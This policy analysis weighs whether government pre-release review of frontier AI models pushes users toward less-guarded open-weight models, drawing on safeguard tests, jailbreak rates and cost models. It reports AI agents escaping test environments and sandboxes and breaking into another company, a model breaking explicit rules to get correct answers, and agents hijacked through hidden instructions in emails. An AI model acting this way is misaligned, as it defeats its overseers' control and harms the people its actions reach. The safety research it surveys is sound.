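Pre-deployment review differs most clearly from these cases in being temporary. Flavour restrictions, age checks and the limits on encryption made the regulated product less attractive for as long as they lasted, which was usually years. People have much less reason to change their habits over a delay of a few weeks than over a check they must pass or a feature they have lost for good. The 16% diversion share from the age-check study is therefore probably too high for a short review of a model with a good predecessor.

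The earlier cases are a much closer comparison if a review leads to lasting restrictions on the model. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before. A programmer who keeps getting such refusals is much like someone who can no longer buy the flavour they like, and may look for an open model that will answer. The refusals would keep pushing users away long after the review had ended.

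## Are exempt systems less tested and more dangerous?

People who call exempt systems more dangerous often conflate three claims: that these systems get less testing before release, that their safeguards are weaker, and that each use does more harm. The leading open-weight models have weaker safeguards than American closed models. But weak safeguards matter only if a model is capable enough to do damage, and the best open models are still less capable than the best closed ones. Displacement raises total risk only if each use does more harm on exempt systems (he) than it would have done on the new frontier model without review (h0). That seems likely for deliberate misuse and for agents that attackers hijack, but doubtful for data exposure and loss of control.

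Almost all the published tests concern Chinese open-weight models. Much less is known about the weaker closed models that also escape review.

### Testing before and after release

The American and British governments test prominent open-weight models, though usually after release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. It also quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI can't have published it until at least a month after the release. The assessment itself would have fitted into the 30 days the American order allows for a review.

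The testers were quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) came out on 23 July. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a small set of hacking evaluations. Neither the UK nor the US government could have ordered the company to hold back the weights, but the results gave defenders a few days' warning.

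Exempt developers can also test their own models. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Their role resembles the early access for "trusted partners" in the American scheme, except that Z.ai alone decided when the model was ready.

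Outside assessments of GLM-5.3 followed over the next two months. CAISI published one on 17 September and Anthropic another on 29 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Testing after release can still help software companies decide what to repair and buyers decide what to avoid. But it can't undo publication of the weights or, as AISI points out, restore the developer's control over users, safeguards and copies.

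Open weights make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. To measure the American models' full capabilities, it used versions that the public can't get, with their outside filters switched off. Buyers can read detailed results for GLM-5.2, including its failures, but officials have not published their results from testing GPT-5.6 before its release. An exempt open model may therefore get less government testing before release but more public scrutiny afterwards.

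### What the safeguards stop

In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters that screen requests. It ran the open-weight models without such filters, as a company hosting them itself might. The American models included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came out before the American framework, so their results are a reasonable guide to the safeguards a new closed model would have without review.

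GLM-5.2's results were mixed. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It still refused most when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten longer tasks in which it had to build a working exploit for a known flaw in the software Chrome uses to run JavaScript. Its refusals seem to depend more on whether the user states a malicious purpose than on what the finished work could do.

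That may explain why the safety non-profit SaferAI got a worse result. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

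Newer open models have not closed the gap. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models.

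Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells safeguarded models that compete with Z.ai's. But tests by the security company Irregular are consistent with their findings. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The contrast was already large in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement also quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the agency may have wanted to stress DeepSeek's weaknesses. The agency's 2026 report on GLM-5.2 is easier to trust because it includes several findings in the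 Chinese model's favour.

Even GLM-5.2's good results overstate how well it is protected, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. CAISI did not test versions with the safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that companies can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a downloaded model further for an innocent purpose, and that standard tests may miss the change. A careful company can add a filter such as Mistral's Shieldstral, but an attacker has no reason to add one.

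Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another safety non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until developers find and fix these flaws, a new closed model's safeguards may offer less protection than the Claude results suggest.

### Deliberate misuse

The harm from an attempt at misuse depends on how likely it is to get past the safeguards, p, and on how much damage it does if it succeeds, k. For the same group of attackers, an exempt model does more harm per attempt than an unreviewed frontier model if:

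p_e × k_e > p_0 × k_0

If the exempt model has no working safeguards, p_e is 1 and the condition becomes:

k_e / k_0 > p_0

An exempt model that can do half as much damage as a frontier model is therefore more dangerous if the frontier model's safeguards let through fewer than half of harmful attempts.

Nobody has measured k directly, but hacking tests give a rough idea of the ratio. The first three rows below come from the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The last comes from Anthropic's tests, which *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises.

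| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Complete attacks on that network in 10 attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | Best two models: 6 and 7 | About 0.15 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | Kimi K3: 0 | Leading models: 20 on average | 0 |
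| Complete browser exploits in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | 0.89 |

Kimi K3 would be more dangerous than the frontier model if the frontier model's safeguards stopped more than about 85% of attempts, assuming only complete network attacks did damage. If damage rose with each step of an attack, the safeguards would need to stop only 40%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on the 41 browser flaws, so its weak safeguards made no difference on that measure. The closed model would be safer than GLM-5.3 if its safeguards stopped just over a tenth of attempts.

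These scores are only loosely related to real damage. An attack that stalls halfway may already have exposed passwords or may have achieved nothing. The simulated network also had no active defenders. The closed models ran without their outside filters, which is appropriate for this calculation because p_0 accounts for safeguards separately.

GLM-5.3's result looks close partly because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, a model from April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind the newest closed models. Even so, open models have improved quickly. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but never finished one. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with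 less than an hour of a researcher's attention. According to Vonk, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

The value of p_0 is uncertain. It was close to zero for the simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues tried on Claude, but Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. For an attacker without those researchers' skills, h_e probably exceeds h_0 for any attack that GLM-5.3 can carry out. For the hardest attacks, a leading closed model could still do more harm if someone got past its safeguards.

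The capability gap may be smaller in biology, though the evidence is more limited. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on a test of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. A model that knows nearly as much and answers more sensitive questions could well be more dangerous. But the test does not measure whether a model could help someone with the practical work of making a biological weapon.

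Weak safeguards can also help defenders. In July, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to fight off an intruder after commercial frontier models refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. This objection is strongest for organisations with few security staff, while a company as technically able as Hugging Face can put an open model to use within days.

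### Hijacked agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. The victim is then an honest user, who may have switched to the exempt model only because the reviewed one was late.

CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack AI models in a simulated office. For each model, it selected the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. In a harder test, an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

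In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

For hijacking, he therefore probably exceeds h0, but the size of the difference depends on which open model people choose. A company that moved to GLM-5.2 would take on less extra risk than one that moved to an old DeepSeek model. It could reduce the risk further by limiting what its agents can do without a person's approval, though a team rushing to replace a delayed model might neglect this.

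### Data exposure

A hospital that runs an exempt model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to the developer. In this respect, the exempt model could be safer than a reviewed one on someone else's server.

Running a model locally also makes audits easier. The hospital can keep complete logs, stay on one version of the model and rerun a request that went wrong. A closed provider may change the model behind a service before anyone investigates. Researchers also need the weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's own.

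But the hospital has to do the security work that a provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing among the tasks an organisation takes on when it runs the model itself. A badly configured server could expose more records than a reputable closed service would. Running the model locally also does not stop a hijacked agent from emailing the records to an attacker.

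An employee who pastes the same records into a Chinese chatbot app gets none of the privacy benefits of self-hosting, even if the model is the same. For data exposure, hₑ is probably below h₀ when a competent organisation runs the model itself, but may be above h₀ when staff use a hosted service that nobody has checked.

### Loss of control

Most of the serious incidents reported in 2026 involved closed models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the attack that GLM-5.2 helped to fight off. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the intruder as GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had tested before its public launch. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar cases. Closed models also took all 19 unauthorised actions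 that AISI counted in its July tests.

These incidents show that closed models can cause serious trouble, but not that they do so more often per use than open models. Suppose closed models caused ten incidents in a million agent runs and open models caused one in 10,000 runs. Closed models would have ten times as many incidents but a tenth of the rate. Nobody has published the run counts needed to compare the actual rates.

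Developers also put their strongest models through demanding hacking tests, sometimes with safeguards switched off, so the models' incident rate may be much higher in tests than in ordinary use. Companies that run open models privately may not notice incidents or may not disclose them. Security researchers reported in the summer that one open model, Kimi K3, had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software.

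GLM-5.3 has also broken explicit rules. When Irregular tested how well the model followed instructions, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite being told not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. This was harmless in a test, but an agent that ignored a rule against touching a hospital's live systems could do a lot of damage. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more access.

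A more capable model can do more damage once it ignores its limits, which tends to make h0 higher than he. But the developer of a closed model can stop it for every customer, while each organisation running an open model has to notice the problem itself. The evidence does not show that he exceeds h0 for loss of control, and for the most capable agents, h0 seems more likely to exceed he.

### How the balance differs between users

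A company that uses AI to summarise contracts is unlikely to attack anyone, whichever model it chooses. Suppose the new closed model would cause it 1 unit of harm per use from hijacking, 3 from data exposure and 1 from loss of control, in arbitrary units, and an exempt model on its own servers would cause 2, 1 and 1. Then h0 is 5 and he is 4, so review could not become counterproductive through such companies switching to the exempt model, however many did. If the company picked a more easily hijacked exempt model, with 4 units of harm from hijacking instead of 2, he would rise to 6, above h0.

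When the user is an attacker, the risk of misuse outweighs all other risks. If the closed model would block nine in ten attempts and the exempt model would block none, the expected harm from using the exempt model (h_e) is ten times that from using the closed model (h_0), for attacks that both models can carry out equally well. A few attackers who switch to the exempt model could then do more harm than a much larger number of companies that switch.

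## Whom a delay holds back

The same overall diversion share can result from very different outcomes. Suppose companies account for 990 of every 1,000 tasks people would give a new model, and attackers for the other ten. If 50 tasks move to exempt systems during a review, d is 5% whether all 50 are contract summaries or ten of them are attempted break-ins. An analyst therefore needs a separate diversion share for each group of users, and an estimate of what each group loses by waiting.

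Ordinary users mostly lose some convenience, since they can still use an older model. Opportunistic wrongdoers would misuse a model that is easy to access but will not work hard to find one. Well-resourced attackers, such as intelligence agencies and large criminal groups, can steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or adapt a foreign one. Defenders, including the volunteers who maintain widely used software, want the new model so they can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. A delay makes the public safer if it mainly holds back wrongdoers, but it could make the public less safe if it mainly holds back defenders.

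### Who finds a substitute first

Commey treats the problem as a race. A laboratory restricts a model useful for both attack and defence, and well-resourced attackers and scattered defenders each look for an adequate substitute. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task, so a model that can replace the restricted one for finding flaws may not replace it for carrying out a whole intrusion.

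Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ. If it has several independent routes, such as theft and a foreign release, their rates add up. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having a substitute by time t is:

1 − e^(−λt)

This assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute next month is the same however long it has been looking. It also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, which is a serious simplification, because a strong new open-weight model could give both groups a substitute on the same day.

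Commey then adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, counting early access more than late access. With a discount rate ρ, the total is:

λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This total rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

### The one-year case

The paper's baseline rates (λ) are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average for a substitute. Immediate release helps a group only if that group would otherwise still lack a substitute, so its expected gain at time t is q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group. The table sets q to 1 for everyone. The table's last column applies the same formula to 30 days, a period that Commey does not consider.

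| Group | Has a substitute after one year | Gain from immediate release, at one year | Gain from immediate release, at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Opportunists, if they never find a substitute | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After a year, release has added about 28% more expected access for defenders than for attackers. After 30 days the difference is 2%, because neither group is likely to find a substitute that quickly. At these rates, a short review holds both groups back almost equally, unless one group already has a substitute when the review starts.

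The rates are assumptions. Commey calls them illustrative and says nobody has measured how long each group needs. Other values can reverse the result. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, immediate release would add 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders after a year.

The paper also studies a different decision: whether to keep a model on controlled servers or publish its weights, either at once or after a period of early access for selected defenders. After an American review, the weights normally stay private and the model runs on the developer's servers, where attackers still face safeguards. Attackers therefore gain less when a review ends than when a model's weights are published.

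### Why faster attackers do not justify release

Even if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, release may still do more harm than good. It does more good only if the protection from defenders' extra access outweighs the harm from giving well-resourced attackers and opportunists extra access too, plus any lasting harm because published weights can't be recalled.

Suppose that a unit of access prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when well-resourced attackers do. In the one-year case, release then leaves a surplus of 0.11 (0.50 − 0.39). Opportunists gain a full unit, so they would cancel the surplus if they did just over a tenth as much harm per unit as well-resourced attackers. The assumption that opportunists never find a substitute is probably too strong, since anyone can use an open-weight model through a hosting company. But the surplus is small enough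 that they could cancel it even if many of them already had a substitute.

The model may also be more useful to attackers than to defenders. Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, which brings their one-year gains closer together, at 0.43 and 0.47.

At the baseline in the paper's full simulation, attackers found substitutes faster, but early access for selected defenders, followed by publication with safeguards, still came out slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access came third, and publication with minimal restrictions last. When Commey varied 13 inputs over 2,048 combinations, controlled access was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32% with wider ones, so it is weak evidence of how often controlled access would be best in practice.

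The case against restricting a model is strongest when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because restriction then deprives defenders of a tool without holding back that state. Restriction could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough opportunistic misuse or lasting damage.

### A head start for defenders

Under the American scheme, trusted partners get a model before the public so they can protect critical infrastructure. Commey's condition for such a head start to help is that the partners deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If partners deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of meeting the condition is:

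μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At the paper's baseline μ of 2.5, protection takes 146 days on average. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw in the software sector. The table applies the formula to both figures, keeping the attackers' rate at 0.95.

| Length of the head start | Probability if protection takes 146 days on average | Probability if it takes 63 days on average |
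|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as in the GPT-5.6 preview | 8% | 18% |
| 30 days | 18% | 37% |
| 168 days | 58% | 82% |

Partners given a 30-day head start fail mainly because they run out of time. Attackers have less than an 8% chance of finding a substitute within those 30 days, so faster repairs would help far more than closing off the attackers' other options. The formula somewhat understates partners' success, though, because it counts a partner that has protected half its systems by the deadline as having protected none.

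The 168 days come from a model in which Landolt and colleagues follow each flaw separately. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write an exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model speeds up their work, but users still install patches at the old pace.

In the simulation, when attackers and defenders both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first, while attackers still had Claude Opus 4.6, made attacks about a fifth less frequent than they were under simultaneous release. The best head start was 24 weeks when defenders had two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when they had one.

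These lengths are rough. A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated how often each step would succeed, and Landolt and colleagues assumed what delay costs the laboratory. They also assumed that attackers have no other way to get the newer model's abilities during the head start. Commey allows for the possibility that attackers find a substitute at any time, which would make a long head start less valuable.

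The model also shows why waiting alone does not help defenders get ahead. If a laboratory withholds a new AI system from everyone, attackers and defenders both keep using the old one. The American government's testing period delays trusted partners along with everyone else, so the partners' head start begins only when testing ends.

Large organisations can achieve a lot with early access. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model. A small project that isn't a partner doesn't get this advantage, but it may not need the newest model to make progress. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on 3 November that, according to the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in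 one month. Maintainers with that many repairs to check may need extra staff more than a better model.

Safeguards can also hold defenders back after a model is released. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the July break-in because the company's records of more than 17,000 attacker actions contained real attack commands. If a review leads a developer to tighten its filters, the extra refusals may hurt defenders more than a few weeks' delay would.

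### Allied states and foreign firms

Foreign defenders may wait longer than American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) examine what the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawal meant for countries without a leading AI developer in *Sovereign by necessity?*. British users lost access like everyone else, even though the UK is a close US ally. Allied governments had no equivalent of the early exemption for approved American institutions.

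Attackers face fewer obstacles because they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or open an ordinary commercial account under a false identity. A country can therefore be "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it.

They advise such countries to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model on domestic servers. A government that moves work to the open model because it fears American restrictions adds to displacement, but the move could still be sensible for the country. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis and Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo.

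Downloading a model is much cheaper than building satellites, but running it can still be expensive. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors, which would rule out most hospitals and small agencies unless they shared a national facility.

The immediate danger to allies is probably small. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with limited money would gain more security by fixing those than by training its own model. Their argument is also based on one sudden withdrawal. A routine review would delay foreign and American firms equally if the model then became available to everyone at once, but foreign firms would fall behind if officials chose mostly American companies as trusted partners and those partners got access long before the public.

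### Do attackers always choose the least guarded system?

Some critics of restrictions argue that wrongdoers pick whichever system has the weakest safeguards, so review affects only law-abiding users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 open models that people had altered to produce harmful content, or derived from such models. It also found criminals on underground forums sharing ways to build cheap alternatives to the malicious AI services sold there. But this count does not show how many criminals use the models or how well the models work.

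If the claim were true, it would also weaken the case that review causes dangerous displacement. Review would not prevent misuse by an attacker who always uses the least guarded system, but that attacker would have used the same system without review, so the use does not count towards d.

One reply is that attackers also want capability. In 2025 a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The group told the model that the work was defensive testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that nobody has independently verified the campaign's success. Still, the group made the effort to deceive a guarded model, although with state backing it could presumably have run an open one.

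Ordinary cybercriminals seem to make similar choices. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied nearly 98,000 threads about AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, and later added data up to July 2026. Forum members mostly adopted mainstream products. From January 2026 many began using Claude, mainly for the routine programming that an illegal business needs. They were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots sold without safeguards, but few described using one successfully. The apparent developers of one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

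Convenience matters too. Forum members who tried open models on their own computers found them slower and less useful, and the models needed expensive hardware. Many preferred to buy cheap accounts for the main commercial chatbots from resellers. The developer's safeguards apply to those accounts, and the developer can close them.

Opportunists are the most likely to give up when a model refuses. After late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the main chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these obstacles deter novices and make abuse harder to scale, though they cannot stop a motivated attacker.

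Sexualised images of real people are a clearer example. In 2023 a forum seller was charging a dollar for each fake nude, which suggests that many buyers could not easily make one themselves. In early 2026 xAI's Grok began producing such images with few restrictions, and it was available on the social network X to many people who would never have looked for a specialist service. The abuse was serious enough to prompt calls for a ban on X.

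Forum posts are an incomplete record, because state agencies do not discuss their methods there and successful criminals have good reason to keep quiet. The data also end before the release of GLM-5.3, so complaints about weak open models may already be out of date. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Some attackers were evidently still paying for access to commercial models even though capable open ones were available. Fewer may do so as open models improve, because they will have less reason to put up with refusals and closed accounts.

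## Should open-weight and foreign models be reviewed too?

If a rule kept open-weight models from being released until they passed the same review as closed ones, a company could not avoid the wait by downloading an open model. But governments probably could not enforce such a rule, because nobody can recall weights once they are published, and many of the best open models come from China.

### The case for covering open models

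Nine days after officials presented the American framework, MacCarthy (2026) argued in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the exemption should end. A model's ordinary use carries much the same risks whether or not its developer publishes the weights, so any reason for the government to supervise the safety of closed models applies to open ones too.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta. During a hacking test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 needed because of a business decision about the weights.

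A workable policy also requires that review make open models safer, that the government be able to restrict the ones that fail, and that foreign developers have a reason to take part.

An open model can pose the same dangers as a closed one and still add little to what attackers can already do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how developers try to estimate this addition, called marginal risk. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology problems relevant to weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b. Anyone could therefore already get much of the dangerous capability elsewhere, although OpenAI's testers concluded that the release could still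 add some.

### What the July campaign opposed

In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, press reports suggested that the administration might ban Chinese models. A White House official called this "baseless speculation". According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, nearly 200 American startups still wrote to President Trump and two senior officials through the new Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, who founded the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and force the rest to buy from Anthropic.

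Larger companies joined in on 24 July, when Nvidia and Microsoft led a letter supporting open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). The letter had about two dozen signatories, including IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral (AI News, 2026). More than 230 other companies and organisations later added their support, according to Lawfare.

Most of these companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, whoever made them, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. OpenAI's position is unclear. The Next Web describes it as pushing for curbs alongside Anthropic, but Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, lists it among the companies behind the open letter and asks whether such support is genuine.

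Their case rests on more than self-interest. According to an essay in Just Security, most universities, startups and public institutions will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on expensive proprietary ones. They can adapt an open model to a local language or legal system. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds the security argument that defensive tools spread more widely when both open and closed models are available. Foreign governments have a further reason to want open models because Washington can cut off their access to closed ones.

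But these are mostly arguments against a ban, and MacCarthy also thinks banning open models as such would be a terrible idea. A startup that runs Kimi K3 could keep running it while officials spent a month reviewing its successor. The delay would be harder on the developer. Reflection AI, an American startup, released its first open-weight model only in October, and a month's delay could hurt a company with one product much more than it would hurt OpenAI.

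The objection to bans applies here too if a model can fail its review. MacCarthy accepts that reviews would be ineffective unless the government could ban models that fail. Companies that build on open models would then have the same fear of losing access that followed the Fable 5 withdrawal, though blocking a model before publication would not take it away from existing users.

### If American open models wait and Chinese ones do not

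The Just Security essay warns that shutting down American open-weight development would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Review is a much milder measure, but reviewing only American open models could have the same effect to a lesser degree.

The break-even formula applies here too. Suppose American open models cause 12 units of harm per use without review and 9 with it, and Chinese ones cause 16. Reviewing the American models then lowers total harm as long as the share of their use that moves to Chinese models stays below:

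(12 − 9) / (16 − 9) = 0.43

If people remove most of the safeguards that the review adds, so that harm falls only to 11, the break-even point drops to 20%. If Chinese open models are no more harmful than unreviewed American ones, no amount of switching can make the review backfire.

The numbers are illustrative, but the last case matters for the debate because a government might reasonably dislike dependence on Chinese technology even if the Chinese models were no more dangerous to use. That objection would be about industrial power and wouldn't show that review raises total risk.

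### Testing something that nobody can recall

Critics of the proposal often argue that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy says that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. Two House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

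MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their answers. This is true but not very convincing, because the developer of a closed model can act against these workarounds, while the developer of a downloaded model can't. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said it had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99% and had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

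Reviewers can assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards, and can test what the model can do without them. If the result is alarming, the developer can still keep the weights private, offer the model only on its own servers, or wait while defenders repair the flaws the model can exploit. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them and these options are gone. That is a reason to test earlier, and to doubt any review that only checks whether the model refuses bad requests.

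It also makes mistakes more serious. Suppose that 5 of every 100 open models are too dangerous to publish, and that a test catches 4 of them but also flags 5% of the 95 harmless ones, or about 5. More than half of the models it blocks would be harmless, and the one dangerous model it misses would stay available permanently. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

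Zhang also notes that British and American government bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have not set out when or how to use it. As recently as July 2024, the White House saw no need to restrict open models, at least for now (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*).

### What a ban could reach

Tony Peng, a journalist whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because people share published weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all these companies. A ban would push the model underground, and ordinary businesses would not want to use it there.

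Both could be right, because they concern different users. A ban on hosting would probably work well against a bank or an airline, but less well against an intelligence agency with its own data centre or anyone who had already copied the model. It would probably also work better for large models, because few people could run one the size of Kimi K3 without a hosting company, while a small one may need only a good desktop computer.

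Opportunists probably fall in between. The forum members that Hughes and colleagues studied found local models slow and awkward, so removing convenient hosts might deter some of them. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) cite public reports of a hacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn with a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. A US ban on hosting such models would have stopped the hacker only if they had relied on an American host.

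This makes it harder to reduce total risk by closing the exemption. Enforcement reaches companies most easily, but a company that runs an open model carefully on its own servers may do less harm than it would with a new closed model. Enforcement has the least effect on the attackers who would do the most harm by switching to exempt models.

Businesses may not know which model they are using. The House committees point out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. They recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Without something like this, a company could obey a ban on a Chinese model in its own data centre and still buy software that depends on that model.

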